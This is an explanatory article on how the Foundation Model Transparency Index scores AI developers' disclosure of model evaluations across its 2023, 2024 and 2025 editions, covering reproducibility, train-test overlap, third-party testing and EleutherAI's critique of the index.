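# How transparency indices score AI developers on disclosing their evaluations

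## What there is to disclose about an evaluation, and how an index scores it

A transparency index repeatedly scores companies against a fixed list of things they could disclose. The best-known index of artificial intelligence developers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which a group led from Stanford University has published three times. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), scored ten companies on 100 items, from the size of the training data to the rules for users. Some items concern evaluations, the tests that developers run on their models and use to support much of what they tell the public about how capable or dangerous a model is.

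A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and adapted to many uses, whereas earlier AI systems mostly did one job each. Training a foundation model is expensive, but other firms can then build on it cheaply. Bommasani and colleagues mention a tutoring program and a bank's internal chatbot that both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A few companies build the prominent models, and thousands of others adopt them. Adopters usually cannot inspect the training data or the tests, so they depend on what the developer chooses to publish.

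An evaluation is a test of a model that yields a measured result. It may measure a capability, such as writing working code, or a risk, such as giving useful help to someone who wants to make a pathogen. It may also measure the effect of a mitigation, which is a change made to the model to reduce a risk. For example, it may measure how often a model trained to refuse dangerous requests refuses them. Many evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes how software, often another language model, marks the answers in automated evaluations, which makes it practical to give many models the same test. Other evaluations need people. Some trials, for instance, compare how well volunteers do a task with and without a model's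 help.

Developers usually publish their results in a system card or model card, which describes a model and its tests and tends to come out on the day of release. The contents of these documents vary a good deal. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities because they found no widely used one and little consistency in the details developers gave. They also note that staff write these documents against commercial deadlines, often from the work of several teams. The American standards agency NIST took a similar view of the wider field. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that ran until March 2026, described consistent practices for transparent and reproducible evaluation as only beginning to emerge.

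The people who read these documents want different things from them. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that a company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks. The company also has to choose between competing developers who all have a commercial reason to publish good numbers. Researchers want to repeat a test and find out where it goes wrong. Governments have to decide how worried to be, and McCaslin and colleagues argue that thorough documentation protects them against both too much caution and too little. When Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff for *Evaluation Cards*, nearly all the technical evaluators brought up whether an outsider could rerun a test, and every policy participant brought up who had reported the result.

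### Four layers of disclosure

Suppose a developer announces that its new model solves 72% of a set of 500 coding tasks, which makes 360 tasks. The developer and the figure are invented. What it could disclose about this test falls into four layers:

- the **result**: the 72%;
- the **settings**: the prompts, tools, number of attempts, model version and compute behind it;
- the **method**: where the tasks came from, how the developer marked the answers, and whether the model had met the tasks in training;
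- **who ran it**: the developer itself or somebody independent.

The announcement covers only the first layer, and does so incompletely, because it gives a percentage without a margin of error. If the 500 tasks are a random draw from a larger stock of similar ones, the standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. A 95% interval then runs from roughly 68% to 76%, so a rival that scores 70% may be no worse. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for evaluation lists failure to quantify uncertainty accurately as a possible fault of common benchmark reporting.

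The first setting to disclose is the prompt. A developer can give a model a coding task in one sentence, or add worked examples and advice on how to proceed, and the two prompts can produce different scores. *EvalCards* (2025), another proposed reporting format, would have developers report results obtained without worked examples separately from those obtained by other strategies, and make the prompts for both available.

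Tools probably matter more for coding. A model that can run its own code, read the error message and try again will fix mistakes that a model without tools has to leave in. A harness is the software that supplies such tools and manages the model's work. According to *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), the gain from tuning often exceeds the gap between one generation of models and the next. So if one model scores 72% with an elaborate harness and a competitor scores 65% with a plain one, the scores do not establish which model is better. A reassuringly low score on a test of dangerous skills may likewise reflect weak elicitation, meaning that the testers did too little to draw out the model's full ability. A claim that a model "cannot" do something therefore means little unless the reader knows the budget that the testers allowed it.

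The number of attempts a model gets at each task can greatly change its score. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 22.5% chance on every task has an expected score of 22.5% if only the first attempt counts, but 72% if it gets five attempts and any success counts. The gain is smaller in practice because real tasks differ in difficulty. Readers therefore need to know the number of attempts and how they were combined, whether by counting any success, taking a majority vote, or having the model pick a single answer.

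Developers can also disclose which version of the model they tested, since it may be an early version or one that runs with more compute than customers will get. For risk tests, it also matters whether mitigations were active. McCaslin and colleagues include both the exact version and the active mitigations on their checklist. They cite the concern that testing a model only with safeguards in place makes it look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

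The hardest item for an outsider to check in the method layer is train-test overlap, the share of a test's questions that also appear in the model's training data. Suppose 100 of the 500 tasks were in the training data and the model solved all of them. It would then have solved 260 of the other 400, or 65%. If 200 tasks overlapped and it solved all of those, it would have solved 160 of the other 300, or about 53%. These are not corrected scores, because a model does not necessarily memorise what it has seen, but overlap is a reason to look closer. Usually only the developer can measure it, because only the developer holds the training data. *Benchmark Contamination* adds that removing known copies of test questions deals with just one of several types of contamination, and that outsiders cannot verify the training-data cutoff dates developers report.

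The method also includes how answers are marked and any changes to a published test. McCaslin and colleagues cite a biology benchmark that OpenAI converted from multiple-choice to open-ended questions for one of its system cards. Scores on a changed test can't safely be compared with other scores on the same benchmark unless the developer documents exactly what it did, though the change may well have improved the test.

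Who ran a test matters because testers have different stakes in the result. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), makes this point and distinguishes developers from third-party evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 reported results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Of the 181 groups of results that came from more than one organisation, 94 diverged by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. This suggests that readers should hesitate to treat one party's score as a fixed property of the model. It does not show that anyone inflated scores, since the organisations may have used different settings and the threshold does not account for chance variation.

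In the same collection, 96.5% of results lacked at least one of a handful of settings needed to rerun the evaluation, such as the limit on the length of the model's answer. For 180 pairings that both the developer and an outsider had reported, outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of these settings and developers supplied none. Actual disclosure could be somewhat better than these figures suggest, because the collection draws on leaderboards, testing software and volunteers' contributions, and may count a setting as missing if the developer printed it only in a system card.

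Developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold details of an evaluation. The questions in a test of biological weapons knowledge may help someone trying to make such weapons, and a coding task that anyone can download is likely to end up in the next model's training data. When details are dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. They also concede that even a very detailed report may not let others fully replicate a test, because it may have used a private version of the model or private software.

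### How an index arrives at a score

The people who make an index first write its indicators, each of which is one item that a developer could disclose, with a written rule for awarding its point. The rule has to be narrow enough that two readers will apply it the same way, and strict enough that the disclosure is worth having. Wan and colleagues tightened several of the FMTI's rules to require more useful disclosures. They had concluded that a description as broad as "text generation" should not earn credit for disclosing a model's capabilities.

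Next they choose the companies and one flagship model from each. Companies release many models and document some better than others, so scoring all of them would take a lot of work and the results would be hard to compare. Bommasani and colleagues chose the model they considered most prominent or most capable, guided by the company's public description. A system card for any other model doesn't count toward the score, however good it is.

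The researchers then gather documents. They can search for public material themselves or ask each company to fill in a report, indicator by indicator. A company can use that report to disclose information it has published nowhere else, so switching methods between two editions can change the scores even if the company's other publications stay the same.

Scorers give each indicator 0 or 1. In the FMTI, two researchers score independently and then resolve their disagreements; in 2023 they agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 decisions before discussion. The companies receive the draft scores and can contest them before the researchers add up the points. Every FMTI indicator counts equally, so a topic's weight in the total depends on how many indicators the designers gave it. The total also covers training data, energy and many other topics, so it can rise or fall while a company's disclosure about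 evaluations stays the same.

A simple index might have three indicators. A developer would earn one point for giving a result, one for releasing the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the test, and one for reporting the train-test overlap. The announcement of 72% on 500 coding tasks would score 1 out of 3, because it gives only a result.

A second developer reports the same 72%. It names the outside laboratory that ran the test, identifies the model version, describes the tools, allows one attempt per task, explains the marking and gives a margin of error. It keeps the tasks private to keep them out of training data, releases no code or prompts, and has not measured the overlap between the tasks and its training data. It also gets 1 out of 3. A third developer releases all its code and prompts, and reports that 450 of the 500 tasks were in its training data.

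| Indicator | First developer: bare figure | Second developer: detailed report, private test | Third developer: everything released, 90% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result given | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Code and prompts released | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overlap reported | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Most readers would learn far more from the second disclosure than from the first, but both receive the same total. Adding one indicator for the tester's identity and another for the number of attempts would distinguish them. Bommasani and colleagues split complicated items into smaller ones for this reason, but they acknowledge that the problem remains. Under their scoring, companies that disclosed very different amounts often received the same point, and a company that just failed to meet the rule got the same zero as one that disclosed nothing. They kept the 0-or-1 scale because it leaves scorers less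 room for personal judgement than a finer scale would. That seems a reasonable compromise for comparing many companies, though it makes small differences between totals hard to interpret.

### Disclosure, good testing and safety

The third developer gets full marks even though its test is nearly worthless, because this kind of index rewards a company for disclosing facts, whatever the facts are. Bommasani and colleagues give an example from another part of their index, where a developer that disclosed paying its data workers one cent an hour would earn the point for wages, while one that paid $20 an hour and didn't disclose it would not. McCaslin and colleagues likewise warn that their own standard covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluation itself.

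A widely used and well-documented test can be a bad one. SWE-bench Verified is a public benchmark of real programming problems that developers long used to advertise their models. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A developer could have published every prompt and setting for its SWE-bench score, earned every available point for doing so, and still have reported a misleading score. Openness still helps, because outsiders can look for such faults only if they can see a test's tasks and how they are marked.

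A transparency score also does not measure safety. A developer may be transparent about a dangerous model, for example by fully disclosing a sound evaluation that shows the model gives real help with a biological weapon. A company that publishes almost nothing may have a harmless model. Bommasani and colleagues expect some companies to use transparency as a shield against regulation, or to collect easy points with minor additions to their documents, so they advise reading the index together with other measures of how a company behaves.

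## The 2023 and 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index

The first two editions of the FMTI use the same 100 indicators and scoring rules, but the researchers gathered the information differently. In October 2023, they searched the public documents of ten developers. The mean score was 37 out of 100, and Meta scored highest, with 54. For the May 2024 edition, they asked developers to write reports about themselves (Bommasani, Klyman et al., *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2024). Fourteen developers did so. Their mean score was 58, and the highest was 85.

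### The evaluation indicators

Of the 100 indicators, 32 cover the resources that go into building a model, 33 the model itself and 35 its distribution and use. Evaluations fall in the middle group, where 14 indicators deal with tests of the model:

- **Results (5).** The developer reports an evaluation of the model's capabilities, of unintentional harm (such as bias or toxic language), of intentional harm (such as fraud, cyberattacks or weapon design), of its mitigations, and of its trustworthiness (such as its reliability).
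- **Reproducibility (5).** Outsiders can reproduce the evaluations of each of those five subjects.
- **Third parties (4).** Outsiders have evaluated the model's capabilities and its risks, and are able to evaluate its limitations and its mitigations.

Eight related indicators require only descriptions and examples. For each of four topics (capabilities, limitations, risks and mitigations), a developer earns one point for a description and another for a demonstration, which is an example the general public can follow, such as a sample of harmful output. Two further indicators cover the model's efficiency, meaning the time and computing power it needs for a stated task.

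This list covers the four layers of disclosure unevenly. Results have five indicators and the identity of the tester has four, though two of those four cover whether outsiders could test the model, not who did. Settings and method share the five reproducibility indicators. No indicator deals separately with prompts, tools, number of attempts or model version. The list omits train-test overlap, so a developer could disclose nothing about it and still earn all 14 points.

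### How strict the rules were

The scoring rules appear as notes in the company reports that the index team published in 2024, among them Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), which covers GPT-4 and gives the scorers' reason for nearly every decision. (CRFM is Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, the home of the index.)

To earn a point for results, a developer had to publish "precise quantifications of the model's behavior". For capabilities and both kinds of harm, the results had to cover more than one capability or harm and be published by the day the model was first released. Scores on standard benchmarks would usually be enough. The notes do not require a margin of error or a minimum number of questions.

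The reproducibility rule looks demanding at first. The test data had to be public, or the developer had to describe it so well that "a reasonable facsimile can be constructed by an external entity". The developer also had to explain its procedure in enough detail for someone who got a different result to find out why. But there were two large exceptions. One was that "evaluations on standard benchmarks are assumed to be sufficiently reproducible", so a developer that used well-known benchmarks did not have to disclose its prompts or its number of attempts. The other was that a developer could earn the point by justifying why its evaluation could not be made reproducible. Under these rules, a company that announced bare percentages on two famous benchmarks could earn both the result point and the reproducibility point for capabilities. (In 2025 Wan and colleagues made the release of code and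 prompts the test instead.)

The benchmark exception did not apply to mitigations. According to the notes, reproducing a mitigation test usually involves comparing the model with a baseline, which may be a version of the model without the mitigation. Outsiders rarely have access to such a version.

Third parties had to be "significantly or fully independent" of the developer. A developer earned the point for capabilities or risks only if a third party had run an evaluation and published the results, and the developer had mentioned them in its own materials. For third-party evaluations of limitations and mitigations, scorers gave the point "even if no third party has yet conducted them". A developer could satisfy the limitations rule by selling access to its model and not forbidding such evaluations in its usage policy.

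Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that they had scored generously, usually rounding up when a disclosure seemed to deserve half a point. They acknowledged this again in 2024 as a limitation of the index.

GPT-4 is a useful example because OpenAI chose it as its flagship in the second edition too, and its points for capabilities, risks and mitigations did not change between the two. It earned 8 of the 14 evaluation points in 2024:

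| Subject | Indicator | GPT-4 | Scorers' reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Evaluation | 1 | Results on many public benchmarks |
| Capabilities | Reproducibility | 1 | Assumed for public benchmarks, though some details of the exam tests were unclear |
| Capabilities | Third-party evaluation | 1 | Outside contractors worked on the school exams, and Casetext and Stanford CodeX on the bar exam |
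| Limitations | Outsiders can evaluate | 1 | Access through OpenAI's interface, with no ban on such tests |
| Unintentional harm | Evaluation | 0 | Some testing, but no substantive details of the prompts |
| Unintentional harm | Reproducibility | 0 | Prompts not described precisely enough |
| Intentional harm | Evaluation | 0 | Some testing, but not quantitative or rigorous enough |
| Intentional harm | Reproducibility | 1 | Prompts provided |
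| Risks | Third-party evaluation | 1 | Extensive tests by the Alignment Research Center |
| Mitigations | Evaluation | 1 | Effects of two training methods measured |
| Mitigations | Reproducibility | 0 | No information on the test data |
| Mitigations | Outsiders can evaluate | 0 | No access to the earlier version of GPT-4 |
| Trustworthiness | Evaluation | 1 | Calibration measured (whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy) |
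| Trustworthiness | Reproducibility | 0 | No information on the test data |

The two scores for intentional harm, which both concern the same appendix to OpenAI's system card, are hard to reconcile. The scorers did not accept the appendix as a rigorous evaluation, yet they gave OpenAI a point for making that evaluation reproducible. Readers who count reproducibility points should therefore check whether the developer also earned the matching result point.

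The third-party point for capabilities is also debatable. OpenAI called the people behind its school exam results "qualified third-party contractors". It's not obvious that a contractor working for the developer is significantly independent of it. The Alignment Research Center's risk tests are a much better example of what the indicator was meant to capture.

### From public search to company reports

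The researchers based the first edition on what developers had made public by 15 September 2023, according to Stanford CRFM. They then gave the companies two weeks to dispute the draft scores. All ten replied, and eight contested at least some of their scores.

Bommasani and colleagues saw several weaknesses in this method. A search could miss documents scattered across the internet. It was often unclear whether a passage satisfied an indicator, so scoring relied heavily on judgement. Companies had no opportunity to disclose more, and the work was expensive. So between December 2023 and January 2024, the team wrote to the leaders of 19 companies to request reports. In February, 14 companies each named a flagship model and sent a draft report addressing all 100 indicators.

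The researchers scored the drafts in March, and from April the companies contested the scores by email and in video meetings over several weeks. A company could clarify what it had written or earn a point by disclosing more. The researchers published the final reports after the companies approved them, and included disclosures that the scorers found useful but insufficient for a point.

The team had hoped that direct answers from developers would make scoring less subjective. But the scorers' rate of agreement before discussion barely changed, from 85.2% in the first edition to 85.3% in 2024, when they disagreed on 206 of 1,400 decisions. This suggests that much of the uncertainty came from the scoring rules rather than the search for information, although the two editions covered different companies and models.

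The new procedure also had drawbacks. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a company could now nominate its best-documented model instead of its most important one, and that the researchers could not check the choice from outside. A company scored zero on any indicator it left blank. In 2023 the researchers had sometimes found qualifying passages that the company didn't think would count, but that could no longer happen.

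Taking part was also voluntary. Cohere and Inflection, which the team had scored in 2023, declined. 01.AI, Databricks and xAI, also on the list of 19, submitted no report. These companies got no score, whereas the first edition would have given them a low one if their public documents disclosed little.

Both editions counted only public information. Some companies that sell mainly to other businesses told the team that they share more with their customers than with the public. An evaluation report given in confidence to a bank or government agency would earn no points, however detailed it was.

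### Which points developers earned

This table shows how open developers were on each topic, with the 2023 score first and the 2024 score second. The scores include points for descriptions and demonstrations.

| Developer and model | Capabilities (of 5) | Risks (of 7) | Mitigations (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4 both times | 5, 5 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Meta: Llama 2 both times | 3, 5 | 4, 5 | 3, 3 |
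| AI21 Labs: Jurassic-2 both times | 3, 4 | 2, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Anthropic: Claude 2, then Claude 3 | 4, 5 | 2, 6 | 2, 2 |
| Google: PaLM 2, then Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 4, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Hugging Face and partners: BLOOMZ, then StarCoder | 4, 5 | 0, 7 | 0, 0 |
| Stability AI: Stable Diffusion 2, then Stable Video Diffusion | 2, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Amazon: Titan Text, then Titan Text Express | 1, 4 | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |
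| Cohere: Command (2023 only) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Inflection: Inflection-1 (2023 only) | 2 | 0 | 1 |

In both years, developers were most forthcoming about what their models could do, earning on average 62% of the capability points in 2023 and 89% in 2024. Only OpenAI earned all five points in 2023, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the StarCoder group all did in 2024. The scoring rules partly explain these high scores, because a developer with good benchmark results wants to publish them anyway and could then earn the reproducibility point with little extra work.

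Developers scored much lower on mitigations, averaging 26% in 2023 and 31% in 2024. Of the eight developers scored in both years, seven had no change in points. In 2023, no developer published a mitigation test that outsiders could reproduce or enabled third parties to assess how well its mitigations worked. Meta and OpenAI each scored three points, so they must have earned the three that remained, for describing, demonstrating and evaluating their mitigations. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), which summarizes the second edition, lists the effectiveness of companies' safeguards among the areas with no real progress.

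For risks the picture changed more. The average developer earned 1.7 of the seven points in 2023 and about 3.3 in 2024. No developer had earned the point for evaluating intentional harms in 2023; four of 14 did in 2024. Yet the numbers for that year fall steadily as the work gets harder:

| Risk indicator, 2024 | Developers with the point (of 14) |
|---|---|
| Describes the risks | 12 |
| Demonstrates the risks | 8 |
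| Evaluates unintentional harm | 5 |
| Evaluates intentional harm | 4 |

The StarCoder group earned all seven risk points, so it evaluated both kinds of harm. Anthropic missed only one of the seven, so it must have evaluated at least one kind. OpenAI earned neither of the points for these evaluations, as GPT-4's report shows. Seven or eight months before the second edition came out, OpenAI had been one of the two best scorers on risks, but it fell behind because its score stayed the same while others rose.

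Trustworthiness was among the least transparent topics in 2024. Developers earned 29% of the available points on it, and OpenAI's measurement of calibration was one of the few disclosures that earned credit. In 2023, only two of the ten developers demonstrated any limitations of their models, although a company can do this with a handful of examples of its model failing.

In 2024, at least one developer earned each of the 14 evaluation points. The only four indicators that no developer satisfied were about the effects of models on society, such as which industries use them. This is a low threshold, because one company is enough to meet it, but it does mean that a commercial developer could make each of the evaluation disclosures.

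The index gives the same zero to a company that hides an alarming test result and to one that never ran the test. When Bommasani and colleagues asked developers why they had not disclosed information, some cited trade secrets or legal exposure, which implies that they had it. Others said they had never collected it and that doing so would be expensive. Outsiders worried about a model's risks would want to know which explanation applies, but they can't tell from the score.

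### How much of the new information concerned evaluations

All 14 companies disclosed something new in 2024. Bommasani and colleagues counted 233 items of previously non-public information, or an average of 16.6 indicators per developer. The companies put some of this information in the reports and some in other documents. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the process.

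New information added 14.2 points to the average score, which would otherwise have been about 44 instead of 58. Developers also disclosed new information on an average of 2.4 other indicators, but it did not satisfy the scoring rule. New information accounted for roughly half of all points scored by AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer.

Most of the new disclosures had little to do with evaluations. In the team's ranking of 13 topics by number of new disclosures, data labour comes first, followed by usage policy and computing power. Risks, mitigations and capabilities come eighth, ninth and tenth. Those three topics also include descriptions and demonstrations, so an even smaller share of the new disclosures was about actual tests. The company Writer disclosed how many chips it had used and its energy consumption, and Aleph Alpha disclosed where its data workers lived. OpenAI's only new disclosure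 was about detecting text written by GPT-4, and amounted to saying that it had withdrawn its detection tool for being inaccurate.

This pattern makes sense because a company can look up who owns its hardware, or state that it hired no outside data workers, in an afternoon, while a proper evaluation takes much longer if nobody has run one. The rules also discouraged late work, since the points for evaluating capabilities and both kinds of harm required publication by the model's release date. Strictly applied, this meant that no new test of an old model such as Llama 2 could earn those points.

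Three models were scored in both editions, so their results are the easiest to compare. GPT-4's points for capabilities, risks and mitigations did not change, while Llama 2 gained three and Jurassic-2 gained five. Because the models were the same, these gains must come from later disclosures, documents the first search missed, or scorers reading the evidence differently. Larger jumps, like Anthropic's from two to six risk points, coincide with a new model and may reflect better testing or better documentation.

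### The EleutherAI critique

Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) criticized the first edition in detail within weeks of its release. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, they argued that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. The piece appeared on the blog of EleutherAI, which develops open language models. Its four authors, who included Stella Biderman, disclosed that they had worked on BLOOMZ, one of the ten models in the index, or belonged to institutions that had.

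The critics mainly distinguish between a model and a hosted service. A research group creates a model once, describes it in a paper and lets anyone download it, while a company that runs a service has customers, terms of use and records of what users do. EleutherAI counted more than ten indicators that make sense only for a service, such as the number of people affected by the model. Hugging Face does not know who runs BLOOMZ on their own computers, and the critics thought that spying on them to find out would be a breach of trust.

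EleutherAI also objected to how the index allocated points. Researchers usually call a project transparent if it releases its data, model and evaluation procedures, but EleutherAI estimated that such a project could score as low as 30 out of 100. Openly releasing the model and its training data was worth only three points. GPT-4 scored 48, although OpenAI had publicly refused to describe its architecture or training method.

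Some of the complaints were about mistakes. For example, the scorers marked BLOOMZ down for not disclosing who owned its hardware, although a paper linked from its documentation included this information. EleutherAI rescored the model at 85%, compared with the index's 53%. The index team recognises only its own scores as valid, according to Stanford HAI's *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the public repository of the project's data.

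The critics expected companies to game the index by hiring staff to write a paragraph for each item on the list, which large firms can afford but small research groups can't. Lambert, who defines transparency as "openness in good faith", thought the first edition used a definition that suits technology companies.

Several of the objections concern evaluations. EleutherAI denied that writing about possible harm makes a developer transparent, and compared it to a gun company handing out pamphlets on firearm injuries. It complained that there were no agreed tests of trustworthiness, and that one of the two works the index cited on the subject was newer than every model scored. It regarded the evaluation of unintentional harm and the reproducibility of that evaluation as two levels of a single question, which the index counted twice by splitting them. It also wanted the index to show scorers'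 disagreements as error bars and to record which scores changed after companies complained.

### The reply, and both sides tested on evaluations

The index team replied to the critics privately, and EleutherAI quoted parts of the reply. The team said that six indicators rewarded developers for releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. EleutherAI found that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned five of the six. The team also said that a developer who collects no user data could earn points by saying so. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything they might be accused of.

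The second edition addressed part of this by having companies write their own reports, which let them choose the model and point to papers that a search might overlook. Hugging Face and its partners submitted StarCoder and came first with 85. (EleutherAI's figure for BLOOMZ is also 85, but this is a coincidence, as the models and projects are different.) The 100 indicators and their equal weights did not change. Some companies asked for a "not applicable" score, but the team declined because its scoring was binary. It also kept the rule that developers must state even obvious facts, so that anyone could rescore a report without guessing. It left changes to the indicators and their thresholds for later editions.

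The 2023 results show little sign that the evaluation indicators disadvantaged open developers. The three developers with open models, Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI, earned 33% of the available points for capabilities, risks and mitigations, compared with 37% for the seven others. Scores varied far more among the open developers than between the two groups, with Meta earning 10 of 17 points and Stability AI earning 3. Open developers did not have the large lead here that they had on data and computing power, where they averaged 53% against 9% for the others.

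The 2024 results support EleutherAI more. The median open developer scored lower than the median closed one on risks, mitigations and trustworthiness. Bommasani and colleagues explain that several open developers had not described or demonstrated any risks, which seems a fair reason for a low score. But they add that open developers often lost mitigation points because they had not explicitly said that they applied no mitigations. Saying so in one sentence would have earned two points, for description and demonstration, without telling anyone how the model behaves. The other three mitigation points make little sense for a model that has no mitigations to test. The critics were right about mitigations, and a "not applicable" option would have solved the problem.

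EleutherAI was less convincing when it treated open weights as the most important factor. Anyone can run their own tests on a model they have downloaded, which is a great advantage, but the weights don't show which prompts the developer used for its published results or whether it ran a test five times and reported the best score. Llama 2 was freely available in 2023 and still missed two of the five capability points. An index of disclosure needs separate indicators for what a developer reports about its own tests.

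The 2024 risk scores support the complaint that some points are easy to earn. Twelve developers described risks and only four or five measured them, but the index gave the same credit for each. A company could earn four of the 12 points for risks and mitigations with descriptions and examples alone. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that developers sometimes answer only the least onerous indicators within a topic. For readers interested in evaluations, the topic scores deserve little weight, and the individual indicators are more useful because they show the gap between describing and testing.

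The objection to double counting is partly right, since an evaluation has to exist before anyone can reproduce it. GPT-4 could not have received its odd pair of scores for intentional harm if the scorers had treated evaluation and reproducibility as successive levels. But merging them into one indicator would hide the fact that OpenAI measured the effect of its mitigations without giving outsiders a way to repeat the measurement. The scorers could have fixed the problem by withholding the reproducibility point from any developer that had not earned the evaluation point.

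Error bars would also have helped. In 2024 the two scorers initially disagreed on about 15 of each developer's 100 indicators. If the disagreements were spread evenly, they affected about two of each developer's 14 evaluation indicators. The scorers settled them through discussion, but another pair might have settled some differently, so a gap of one or two evaluation points is weak evidence that one company discloses more than another.

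## The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index

For the third edition of the index, published in December 2025, Wan and colleagues kept nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. The average score fell from 58 to 41, and individual scores ranged from 14 (xAI and Midjourney) to 95 (IBM). In Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* (2025), the index team presented the drop as a decline in transparency, although the indicators and the set of companies had also changed.

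Companies published evaluation results far more often than they gave outsiders the means to check them. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models can do, but only two earned the point for making those results reproducible, and none reported train-test overlap.

### Who took part and how the scoring worked

In late April 2025 the team wrote to 23 companies. Seven agreed to write reports about themselves: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer, all of which had also done so in 2024. Bommasani and colleagues note on the index's website that this was 30% of the companies contacted, down from 74% the year before. Of the companies that declined, one said it did not consider itself an AI developer, another thought this kind of transparency unsuitable for a company that sells to businesses, and a third said its staff were too busy.

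In 2024 the index scored only companies that participated. In 2025 the team itself wrote the reports for six companies it considered too important to leave out: Anthropic, xAI, the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, the French company Mistral, and Midjourney, which makes an image generator. The index again scored each company on one flagship model, fixed as of May 2025. These models include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 (Stanford CRFM, 2025), so the scores describe how companies documented the models of early 2025.

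For the six companies without reports of their own, the researchers searched public documents by hand. They also ran an AI agent, built on Claude 4, which could make up to ten searches per indicator on a company's own web pages and read the PDF files it found. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, but it overlooked information they had found on eight. On the 30 indicators about the model itself, which include those on evaluations, it found additional information on about four per company. This suggests that the 2023 edition, which relied on human search alone, missed some disclosures. Because the agent also returned material that only looked relevant, the researchers reviewed everything it found, and they decided all the scores themselves.

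Before discussion, the two scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions, compared with 85.3% in 2024 and 85.2% in 2023. More specific rules probably helped, as did the sample answers the team now supplied with every indicator. Scorers can also easily agree on a zero when a company has disclosed nothing, which probably happened more often in 2025. The 138 disagreements come to about 11 per company, including about one on the nine evaluation indicators if they were spread evenly across all indicators.

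All 13 companies then received their draft scores and could respond. On average, they clarified or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.7 points. Nearly a quarter of the final average came from this stage, and AI21 Labs alone gained 19 points. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for those that left the work to the team. Wan and colleagues think the gap is mainly because a company can disclose information in its report that wasn't already public, but they add that companies unwilling to write a report may be more secretive anyway.

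The Stanford centres that house the index have partnerships with Google and IBM. Wan and colleagues disclose the partnerships and state that they did not affect the scores.

### Nine indicators on evaluations

Nine indicators deal with tests of the model, down from 14 in the earlier editions. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* includes the full rules, which this table shortens:

| Indicator | What earns the point | Developers with the point (of 13) |
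|---|---|---|
| Capability results | Figures for several capabilities, published at release | 12 |
| Capability reproducibility | Open-source code and prompts for repeating all the reported capability evaluations | 2 |
| Train-test overlap | The overlap for every reported capability evaluation, and how the developer measured it | 0 |
| Risk results | Figures for most of the risks the developer lists, published at release | 4 |
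| Risk reproducibility | Open-source code and prompts for repeating all the reported risk evaluations | 1 |
| Pre-deployment evaluation by outsiders | The testers' names, the terms of their work and any payments | 2 |
| Contracted risk evaluators | How many parties the developer has contracted to evaluate risks, and of what kind | 5 |
| Effect of mitigations | Risk results before and after the mitigations | 3 |
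| Mitigation reproducibility | Open-source code and prompts for repeating all the reported mitigation evaluations | 0 |

The biggest change is that, for a result to count as reproducible, the developer now has to release open-source code and prompts for every evaluation of the kind being scored. Scorers used to assume that anyone could reproduce a result on a standard benchmark. The released code can differ from the code the developer used internally, as long as outsiders can get the same results with it.

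The requirement to cover every evaluation is harder to meet for developers that run many of them. A company that reports two public benchmarks can meet it by pointing to their code, but a company that reports 40 evaluations fails if even one is private. OpenAI had published testing software for many benchmarks, but it lost the point for risks because the software did not seem to cover some of its tests, such as one in which the model attempts cyberattacks on a simulated computer network.

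Developers can also no longer earn the point by justifying why they keep a test private. Those that test for knowledge of biological weapons have the best reason to withhold their questions, but the new rule leaves them no safe way to earn the point for risks. IBM, the only company that earned it, used a public set of prompts about subjects such as violence, discrimination and substance abuse. The rules give no credit for the alternative that McCaslin and colleagues recommend, in which an independent body inspects the dangerous details and publishes a statement.

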